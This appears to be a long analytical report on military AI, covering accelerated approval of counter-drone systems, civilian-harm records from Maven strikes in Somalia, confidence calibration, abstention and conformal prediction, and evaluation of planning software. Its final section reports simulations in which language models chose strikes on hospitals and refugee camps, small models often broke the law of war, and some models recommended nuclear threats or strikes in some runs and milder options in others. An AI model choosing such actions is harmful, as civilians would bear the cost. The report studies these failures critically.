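A war may leave even less time. The Decoder reports that the strategy for warships and Marine units would create an "AI War Council" to approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance. Choosing shortcuts in peacetime is much better than improvising them, and the council could protect the quickest steps. The sealed test takes three days here and automatic return takes none, so a force in a hurry can keep both. It would do better to save time by shortening the training and beginning with a smaller cell.

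### Approvals that can safely go faster

Most of an American program's waiting time has nothing to do with its model's accuracy. In a mid-2026 survey cited by Kane and Chaudhry, no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting security accreditation in under six months. Programs often had to repeat the whole review to move software from one service to another, even though Congress has passed a law providing for the services to accept each other's reviews. The schedule above works only if a program gets provisional security approval in ten days. This faster approval would not affect the sealed test.

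Hegseth's memorandum on counter-drone systems, dated September 28, 2026, applies this idea to weapons like the fictional Gatehouse. It directs officials to create a single process that cuts security approval from months to days or weeks for systems that have passed their tests, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*. The trade site ExecutiveGov lists further changes:

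- Officials must use another service's or agency's existing approvals and test results to speed up requests from commanders who face the same threat.
- If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will grant interim, conditional or time-limited approval while the longer paperwork continues.
- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.
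- Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

These are sensible rules for radars and launchers, and they could work for AI if officials read them carefully. Suppose a desert base has tested Gatehouse and a foggy base wants to buy it. Both bases face the same drones, so the foggy base should be able to rely on the desert tests of the radar and the interceptors, but not on those of the thermal classifier, because the weather is different. An interim approval suits this case. For 60 days, the duty officer could make the firing decisions in fog while the base's cameras record the flights that testers need. The approval should then expire unless someone renews it on new evidence. The rules should also define "material change" to include any update to the classifier.

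The memorandum is less balanced about who must explain a decision. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected copy dated November 5 tells officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction." Recording the risks of delay is good practice, but officials who must justify every refusal and not every approval will learn to approve. Requiring a signed reason for both, with the test results attached, would add perhaps an hour.

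The Pentagon's software instruction, in effect since September 8, supports several steps of the pipeline. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that each part of the department must check that an AI tool's benchmarks are good enough before deployment and monitor them continuously afterward. Developers must treat code written by AI as "unverified input," and a person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. Teams must also record which models, versions and major datasets they used to generate or test software. ExecutiveGov adds that programs must plan testing early and connect operational evaluation to the automated systems that build and deliver software.

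That is most of what a careful engineer would ask for. The major gap is that each part of the department decides for itself which benchmarks are sufficient, so the people who want the tool can set the passing score. These accounts describe no rule against setting it after seeing the test results.

Lugo and Davis looked for similar gaps in the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), they traced two hypothetical programs, one for AI and one for ordinary software, through the documents and decisions that the pathway requires. At each point they judged whether official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support. The guidance consistently supported modular software development and general cybersecurity, but it was weak or absent on managing training data, tracing a model's versions,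 deciding when to retrain and dealing with declining performance.

Other Pentagon documents cover some of this, but each program office has to find them and work out how they apply, so two offices may do it differently. Lugo and Davis recommend a branch of the pathway designed for AI. They studied documents, not how real programs behave, and a good office may do more than its guidance requires. They also collected the documents in November 2025, and the September instruction has since addressed part of the problem by requiring records and monitoring. It would help further if the pathway itself specified what drop in performance triggers a retest.

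### Learning from mistakes in use

A force can't learn from a strike if it doesn't know whether AI contributed to it. In March 2026 a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm. A useful log would record the model's version, the evidence it was given and the date of that evidence, the model's output, the reviewer's decision, and how long that decision took. The software can record all of this without slowing anyone down.

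Near misses, wrong recommendations that someone stopped in time, are valuable because they are more common than disasters. If reviewers catch 80 percent of bad recommendations, they stop four for every one that gets through. Busy analysts won't fill in a separate form for each, so the button that rejects a target should also file the report and open a field for a brief reason. Commanders also have to keep these reports from affecting analysts' careers, or the reports will stop.

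Following up on casualties is harder because the evidence is often in territory the force doesn't control. After strikes near Jamaame, Somalia, in November 2025, US Africa Command concluded that the evidence did not link it to the reported deaths of 10 to 12 civilians. The command did not say whether it had interviewed witnesses, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*. A UN-led monitoring network counted 12 deaths there but couldn't establish who caused each one because there was also ground fighting.

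"Not established" is a fair finding in such a case, but a force that records it as zero deaths will overrate its targeting. US forces had confirmed 5 civilian deaths in Somalia as a whole, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimated 91 to 167. Both figures may be wrong. Official reviews sometimes acknowledge heavy losses. The Pentagon's latest annual report acknowledged more than 140 civilian deaths in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). To evaluate a model, a force should record unresolved cases separately and calculate the model's error rate with and without them.

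In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson argues for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Pausing all use of Maven would be hard to defend during a war, since staff would have to go back to slower methods while the enemy kept firing. A narrower pause could work. After a strike like the one on Minab, for example, a force could stop using AI-generated lists of fixed targets until it found the cause, but keep using the software against moving missile launchers.

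### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars and The Intercept on November 18, 2026, compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after the military introduced Maven there in December 2017. It uses records from Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

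| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but there were so few strikes in the earlier period that this rise could easily be due to chance.

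Maven could have contributed, since one of its purposes is to find more targets faster, but other things also changed. President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017, according to The Intercept (2019). Before that, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The looser rules applied to about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period, so they could have raised the numbers even without AI.

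It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven, since operators disconnected it in the first Somalia trial and the Pentagon does not disclose which strikes involved AI. Bot Mutiny quotes the study's conclusion that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

In the Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. These data contain no such evidence, but they couldn't have revealed a modest improvement. If Maven had prevented ten deaths while the looser rules caused many more, the totals would still have risen.

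Palantir answered that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The article includes no response from the Pentagon. The military did respond to one case Shabibi describes, from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. After Maven detected the vehicle, someone still had to judge whether the people in it were a threat, and the public doesn't know what evidence that person had.

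A better study would need the military's help. If commanders had introduced Maven at one base several months before another, kept the same rules for strikes at both, and logged each strike that used it, researchers could have compared the two bases over the same period. The Pentagon could still do this with the next version.

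## When a model's confidence score can be trusted

Tests measure how often a model is wrong overall, but an analyst looking at one yellow box needs to know how much to trust that box. Many models attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each label they assign, and people naturally read a score of 0.95 as a 95 percent chance that the label is right.

A model's confidence score can be badly wrong. In 2021 the Air Force tested an experimental target-recognition program. It performed well with a sensor that looked for a single missile from an oblique angle. With a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25 percent of the time but 90 percent confident, as Major General Daniel Simpson recounted in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson blamed the training data.

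### How to check a score

The software calculates the score from the model's raw outputs. Suppose an image of a vehicle produces outputs of 4 for "launcher," 1 for "truck" and 0 for "ambulance." The software raises *e* to the power of each output and divides each result by their total, which gives "launcher" a score of 0.94. If training had made the outputs twice as large, the label would be the same but the score would be 0.997. This calculation does not tie either score to how often such images actually show launchers.

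Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, staff collect cases with known answers, group them by score and count the correct labels in each group. These are the results for a fictional model that labeled 1,000 vehicles.

| Score band | Vehicles | Average score | Share labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90–1.00 | 400 | 0.96 | 92% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 250 | 0.85 | 80% |
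| 0.70–0.79 | 150 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 120 | 0.65 | 55% |
| 0.50–0.59 | 80 | 0.55 | 45% |

The model is overconfident in every band. Its average score is 0.83, but it is right only 77 percent of the time. The gap between score and accuracy, averaged over all the vehicles, is about 6 percentage points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error. Accuracy estimates are less certain for the small bands. The lowest band has only 80 vehicles, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34 to 56 percent.

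The size of this error depends partly on where the tester draws the bands, so ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer the Brier score, which needs no bands. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always stating 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

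To be useful, a score has to rank correct labels above wrong ones as well as being calibrated. A model that gave every vehicle a score of 0.77 would be perfectly calibrated on this test, but its scores wouldn't help anyone choose which labels to check.

Engineers can often reduce overconfidence after training. In temperature scaling, they divide all the model's raw outputs by a single number fitted to a set of labeled cases. Dividing outputs of 4, 1 and 0 by two lowers the score for "launcher" from 0.94 to 0.74 and leaves the label unchanged. The correction becomes less reliable as the cases the model later processes differ more from those labeled cases.

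### Letting the model decline to answer

A system abstains when it declines to answer and passes the case to a person. Usually it answers only if its score is above a threshold. For the same 1,000 vehicles, raising the threshold has these effects.

| Threshold | Vehicles the model labels | Wrong labels | Error rate | Vehicles passed to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 228 | 23% | 0 |
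| 0.70 | 800 | 130 | 16% | 200 |
| 0.80 | 650 | 82 | 13% | 350 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 32 | 8% | 600 |

The idea goes back at least to work by Chow in 1957, according to *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022). Chow's later rule, from 1970, sets the threshold from the penalties for wrong answers and refusals. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example in which the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a refusal. The system should then answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8. The rule requires true probabilities. The fictional model is overconfident, so a vehicle label with a score of 0.81 would clear the threshold but is probably less than 80 percent likely to be right.

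This approach is now called selective prediction, and researchers study the trade-off in the table between answering more cases and making fewer mistakes. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that Chow's rule is also based on the assumption that whoever receives a refused case is always right. Learning to defer, introduced in 2018, drops that assumption. Developers train the system on past decisions by both the model and people, so that it hands over a case only when a person is likely to do better. If the model is right 70 percent of the time in fog and the analyst 60 percent, a low score is not a reason to give the analyst the image. Neither is accurate enough for a strike, though, so the force needs another sensor.

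At a confidence threshold of 0.80, reviewers have to examine 350 vehicles, which takes 58 hours at ten minutes each. These are also the hardest images to label. The model would have mislabeled 42 percent of them, compared with 13 percent of those it labeled without review, and reviewers will often struggle with the same blurred or half-hidden vehicles.

Suppose analysts working alone mislabel 16 percent of all 1,000 vehicles, about the rate in the XVIII Airborne Corps's test, but 25 percent of the 350 difficult ones. A planner who applied the 16 percent average to those 350 would expect 138 errors from the model and analysts together, 22 fewer than the analysts would make alone. The real total would be about 170, ten more than the analysts would make alone. Some commanders would accept ten more errors to save 650 reviews, but they can learn how many to expect only by testing analysts on the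 cases the model refers to them.

A model's abstention can also change how people judge. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each case had up to three possible causes, which an AI model assessed separately. For some clinicians, the software hid the model's wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message saying the model "defers to you."

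On these judgments, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 percent of the time without AI, 55 percent when the model abstained and 50 percent when they saw the wrong predictions. After an abstention, they withheld a treatment the patient needed in 42 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent without AI. Yet each had confirmed beforehand that an abstention didn't mean the patient was free of the condition.

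An analyst who sees labels on three vehicles and "no assessment" on a fourth may likewise treat the fourth as unimportant. Experience with such tools might help. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used them before and by 13 among the rest, though Jabbour and colleagues caution that the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

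Conformal prediction produces a set of labels instead of one label and a score, and the set contains the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. It works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) sets out the usual procedure, which could go as follows for the vehicle model.

1. Hold out 99 vehicles whose true labels the staff know and which the developers did not use in training.
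2. For each vehicle, subtract the model's score for the true label from 1. If the vehicle is a truck and the model gives "truck" 0.75, the error is 0.25.
3. Rank the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For each new vehicle, keep every label with a score of at least 0.30, because its error would be no more than 0.70.

If a new vehicle gets 0.75 for "launcher," 0.20 for "truck" and 0.05 for "ambulance," the set contains only "launcher." If the scores are 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08, the set contains both "launcher" and "truck," and the system can pass the case to a person.

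The guarantee follows from the ranking. If the new vehicle comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. The error therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, and when it is, the set contains the true label. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same reasoning to decide when to issue an alert during a test flight.

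Conformal prediction's 90 percent guarantee covers all of a system's outputs together, so the outputs that give a single label may be right less often. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, describe a system with two possible labels that gives both in 90 percent of cases and only the wrong one in the other 10 percent. It meets the guarantee because its output includes the correct label 90 percent of the time, but every single-label answer is wrong. They therefore advise against using conformal prediction to choose which outputs to accept. A force that wants to make that choice should set a confidence threshold by testing the accuracy of the answers above it, which may take thousands of labeled cases.

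### How decoys break the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the held-out ones so closely that shuffling them together would make no difference. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) calls this condition hard to verify and often false in practice. Mehrtens and colleagues trained models to find tumors in slides from three clinics, and the guarantee failed on slides from two others. It also failed when they changed only the proportion of slides with tumors. A war can change proportions too, for instance when ambulances rush into a town after an attack and make up a larger share of its vehicles.

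An enemy can break the condition on purpose. Suppose the sets omit the true label for 100 of every 1,000 real vehicles, which is within the guaranteed 10 percent limit. The enemy then puts out 300 plywood launchers, and for 240 of them the set contains only "launcher." The sets now omit the true label for 340 of 1,300 objects, or 26 percent, while the screen still shows 10 percent. More decoys, or more convincing ones, would raise the error rate.

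The force can recalibrate the model. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the guarantee at the new clinics by recalibrating with 1,000 new labeled images. On a battlefield, however, someone has to find out which launchers are plywood decoys before the images can be labeled, and the enemy can change the decoys' design after the force recalibrates.

Another option is to include deceptive cases in the held-out data from the start. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, deliberately distorted the held-out inputs and found that the prediction sets then contained the correct answer at close to the target rate across a range of attack strengths. This protects well against tricks that the force can imitate in advance.

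### Why the average can hide the ambulances

Even without an enemy, a model can meet a 90 percent guarantee and still fail completely on a rare class. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles are ambulances, its prediction sets can omit "ambulance" for all 20 and the true label for 80 other vehicles, and still contain the true label for 90 percent of the vehicles.

Results on real data come close to this. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov applied conformal prediction to models that classify chemical compounds, with a target of including the right answer in 90 percent of the prediction sets. When the rarer of two classes made up 23 percent of the compounds, the sets included it in 64.8 percent of the cases where it was the right answer. That fell to 38.9 percent when the rarer class made up 16 percent, and to 4.2 percent when it made up 8 percent. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention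 for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) reports the same problem outside chemistry, with an average of 30.5 percent for the rare class across 15 datasets against the same target.

The remedy is to calculate a separate cutoff for each label, using only cases with that label. This raised the three chemical results to between 89 and 95 percent but made the answers less definite. For the rarest class, the average set grew from 0.99 labels to 1.75 out of a possible two, so most sets contained both labels. In a targeting cell, those cases would go to people.

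Separate cutoffs also require enough labeled examples of each class. According to *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026), the minimum for an error rate of α is 1/α − 1 examples, or 9 ambulances for a 10 percent error rate and 99 for 1 percent. With fewer, the method has to include "ambulance" in every set, which is safe but means people must check every case.

Developers have often used up their few examples of a rare class in training, leaving none to set that class's cutoff. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) proposes estimating the cutoff from classes that do have data, but its guarantee still covers only the overall average. For ambulances, collecting more images from the country where the force will operate would be better. Even then, the 1 percent would be an average over all ambulances, and the model could do much worse on unmarked ones at night.

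### Scores in unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift affects a model's confidence scores as well as its accuracy. Air Force Times reports that Maven's accuracy drops from its usual 60 percent to below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Its confidence scores would have to fall by as much to stay calibrated. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that calibration can get worse even when accuracy is partly preserved.

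Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner or a new location. Confidence scores were better calibrated for models that started from a large pretrained system and for groups of models whose answers were combined. For single models, adding a few unrelated images to the cases used for recalibration also helped. But improving calibration in new conditions often made it worse in familiar ones, so a force that expects to fight in the conditions it tested in may not want that trade-off.

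*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) is more encouraging. It found that the calibration of recent image models stayed stable under severe shifts that badly affected older models, and improved in one test. That could happen if the recent models start out underconfident, since harder images would lower their accuracy toward their confidence scores. If so, even harder images could make them overconfident. Neither study used military imagery, so a force would still have to measure calibration on images from its own sensors.

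A low score also does not reliably flag objects that a model has never seen. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguous cases, such as an image that could show either a launcher or a truck, from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. Novel cases include objects built to mislead the model.

Developers try to catch novel cases with detectors that flag uncertain scores or unusual patterns inside the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) explains why these detectors often fail. A model trained to distinguish cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two, so it may confidently call an airplane a dog if the airplane shares some of the features it associates with dogs.

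In a test of 14 image models, score-based detectors set to accept 95 percent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones. Larger models did better but still made many errors. Adding an "anything else" category helped only when the training examples resembled the unfamiliar images the model later encountered.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models with the same design but different training and found that a model's accuracy does not indicate how well a detector for unfamiliar objects will work. The detector therefore needs its own test. An alarm is a good reason to stop, but the absence of one is weak evidence that an object is familiar.

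### When a language model says it is sure

An analyst can ask a language model how confident it is in its summary of a target folder. If the model answers "90 percent", it generated that figure the same way it generated the summary. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it studied, but the confidence they stated was almost unrelated to that signal. The stated figures became much more accurate when adjusted to match it. Users of commercial models usually can't make this adjustment because they have no access to the models' internals.

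*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models were 88 percent confident on average and right 79 percent of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and very overconfident on hard ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age. When the guess had to be within a year of the truth, their confidence was 34 percent, but the real chance of being right was about 10 percent. Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on this test.

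How far a confidence score can be trusted depends heavily on the model. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best two had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 did worse than random guessing with a constant stated confidence of 25 percent. One of those five was among Google's newest models in the study, so an update can make stated confidence less reliable.

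The most recent study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved problems in research mathematics that it had at least an even chance of solving, and then to try them. On the 87 problems that qualified, the model's average forecast was a 62 percent chance of success, but it solved only nine (10 percent). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by forecasting 50 percent every time.

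The forecasts were still useful for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or higher, and 5 of the other 70. These numbers are small, and a forecast made before starting work differs from confidence in a finished answer. Picking only problems with high forecasts also tends to select the ones a model has overrated. The same would happen if a targeting staff looked only at the folders its model was most confident about.

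### What a score can support on its own

If a force has checked a model's calibration in the conditions where it is operating, staff can use the confidence score to judge what an image resembles and how often such labels are wrong. The score can help them decide which detections to open first, or estimate that about 8 percent of the labels in the top band are mistakes. A language model's stated confidence can help staff rank folders, but they shouldn't treat it as a probability until they have tested it on folders with known answers.

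A confidence score can't support a claim about something the input doesn't show. With the outdated record on the Minab school, even a well-calibrated model could have given the site a high score as a military target. Only evidence from another source can show whether a launcher is plywood, whether an aircraft with a broken transponder is friendly, or whether a building has changed its use.

A source used to check the model should fail for different reasons than the model does. Suppose 92 percent of the objects that the camera model confidently labels as launchers are launchers. A signals unit picks up a certain radio signal from 70 percent of real launchers and from 5 percent of the objects the model mistakes for them. If the unit hears the signal, the chance that the object is a launcher rises from 92 to 99.4 percent. If it hears nothing, the chance falls to 78 percent. If the enemy's decoys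 transmit the same signal as often as real launchers do, hearing it does not raise the chance.

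## Plans and forecasts that cannot be checked against a fact

A second sensor can help settle whether an object is a launcher because the answer already exists. But planning software also makes claims about the future. For example, it might recommend that a brigade cross a river by the northern bridge at dawn on Thursday because it predicts that the enemy battalion on the far bank will withdraw on Wednesday.

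An engineer can check today whether the northern bridge will carry a tank, and the brigade will know on Thursday whether the battalion left. But nobody will ever know for certain whether the northern bridge was the best choice, because the brigade can't go back and try another crossing under the same conditions.

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King call questions with a right answer "puzzles" and questions without one "mysteries." Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, applies the distinction to military AI. Identifying a tank is a puzzle, while choosing a plan is a mystery. Pfaff points out that a plan may fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning.

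### Why accuracy tests do not carry over

Testers measure accuracy against a list of right answers, such as the label "tank" for an image, but they can't make such a list for plans. They could count victories instead, but they would need about 350 comparable battles with each piece of software to tell one whose plans succeed 70 percent of the time from one whose plans succeed 60 percent of the time. That is about 700 battles in total, nearly as many as the 752 from 1904 to 1991 in a database that Gallitelli (2025) cites in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, and those battles are hardly comparable with one another.

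The enemy can also react to a forecast. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, which lack good models and directly observed data. Predicting a shell's path doesn't change it, but an enemy commander who learns that the brigade expects a withdrawal may stay and mine the bridge.

A confidence threshold doesn't work for plans, because they are neither right nor wrong and staff can't check whether their scores are calibrated. Forecasts with a date are easier to check. If the software makes hundreds of them, staff can count how many came true. But the brigade's own actions affect the result. If the software forecasts that an enemy battalion will leave by Wednesday, and the brigade's artillery drives it out that day, the forecast comes true, but not because the software's reasoning was right.

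When people can't measure what matters, they may count something else. In Vietnam the Pentagon used the number of enemy dead as a sign of progress. Units inflated the figures, and the count was a poor indicator of the enemy's will to continue. Gallitelli cites a later study in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count a good measure.

### CSET's questions for planning software

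CSET proposes judging decision support software by its scope, its data and the people who use it. For the river crossing, the staff would first ask whether the developers built the software for this kind of operation. They would then ask how many real withdrawals its training data contain, and whether any of the data reflect enemy deception. Finally, they would ask whether its fluent explanations lead officers to accept bad advice.

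The criteria contain no pass marks, but CSET's recommendations are more specific. CSET says commanders should set when, where and in what circumstances staff may use the software. It also recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an exam, that units renew their certification regularly, and that a designated officer record failures.

Much of a staff's planning is closer to calculation than to prediction. In their 2026 report on uses beyond targeting, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine the supply of ammunition to artillery units, which run out sooner now that software finds targets faster. Staff can check where the shells are and how many a truck holds. They have to forecast how many shells a battery will fire tomorrow, but they will know by that evening whether the forecast was right and can send more trucks if it was too low. Software suits this work, but the gains are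 still projected because the tools the report proposes do not exist yet.

The report also recommends putting new tools into command centers during real operations, so that engineers get feedback from users. That feedback would be quick and clear for ammunition but much weaker for a choice between battle plans, since an operation shows the outcome of only one plan.

### Can anyone measure "fit"?

Pfaff addresses the problem by judging the whole team of people, software and data on how well it suits its mission and surroundings. This "cognitive fit" has three parts. Representational fit means the team notices relevant information and presents it clearly. Inferential fit means it reaches plausible explanations that can guide action. Adaptive fit means it decides in time and revises its views as events unfold.

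Pfaff doesn't reject reliability as a measure, and it works well for identifying vehicles. But a test of the software together with its users might detect automation bias, which a test of the software alone can't.

Pfaff gives no scale for fit, but an exercise could measure parts of it. Umpires could change 20 important facts, for example by closing a bridge or moving an enemy unit. They would record how many changes the staff noticed and how long they took to revise the plan. They could also plant a false assumption and see whether the staff dropped it when reports contradicted it.

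Wins and losses in exercises would be less useful. If staffs with the software won 12 of 20 exercises and staffs without it won 8 of 20, a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

"Fit" is partly measurable, although it is unproven that staffs who score well in exercises also do well in war. A team that keeps failing can always say it is adapting, so someone should set the pass marks before the exercise. Pfaff compares a command to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. That standard is reasonable for reconnaissance but not for strikes, which require both good fit and reliable facts because each miss may kill civilians.

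### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials, called DASH, that compared AI tools with human planners. In the first, the tools cut the average decision time to about a seventh, according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. The tools' errors were "on par with human error," an Air Force colonel said in a Breaking Defense article.

For the second trial, seven developer teams had two weeks to write software that matches weapons to targets. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times as many per minute. The Air Force's own article, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, describes the software as being as accurate as people. But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major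 General Robert Claude said some of the AI plans would not have worked. Their errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley mentions one case in which 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 percent. If 70 percent of the solutions were valid, 90 of every 300 would be faulty, and no staff could find subtle errors in that many plans by reading them.

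In the third trial, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to solve problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. People took about 19 minutes to produce options, and 48 percent of those options were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool scored 97 percent, and the tools were up to 90 percent faster, according to the official account, DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*.

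This comparison favors the software in several ways. It sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The operators were deliberately put under stress and worked outside their usual specialties with unfamiliar data. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the winning company had reformatted the briefing's spreadsheets and text so that its tool could read them. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, which had caused trouble in the second trial, so people announced its effects. The colonel in charge said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that troops can carry out.

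Even so, the gap between 97 and 48 percent is too large to ignore. Software can track every missile's range and every aircraft's fuel at once, while tired people forget some of them. But these are the parts of a plan that can be checked. The scores measure whether a plan could work, which is much easier to judge than whether it would beat an enemy who responds.

### Language models in simulated wars

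A workable plan can still be illegal. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated conflicts, 30 per model. In each conflict, one model played six countries for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Five of the 30 were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

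At least one country struck a civilian target in about 17 percent of Gemini's simulations, a third of GPT-4o's and two-thirds of Llama's. Llama averaged 3.5 such strikes per simulation, or about 1.4 percent of the 252 actions available. A headquarters could not tolerate software that proposed bombing a refugee camp even that often. The models also chose more harmful strikes on dual-use and civilian targets over time, with the average casualty value per strike rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Drinkall based these values on three past attacks for each kind of target, so they are useful for comparing models but not for predicting deaths.

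These models are old, and newer ones may follow the law better. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945. The leading closed models mostly complied with the law of war, but small models suited to devices in the field violated it at rates approaching 70 percent. This is a problem for units that have to rely on a small model when they lose their connection to a data center. Having models write out their reasoning first reduced violations, and removing information from the scenarios made the advice much worse.

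A model can give different answers to the same question. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions on nuclear policy to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. They asked each question five times, with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, models gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

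A model can be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

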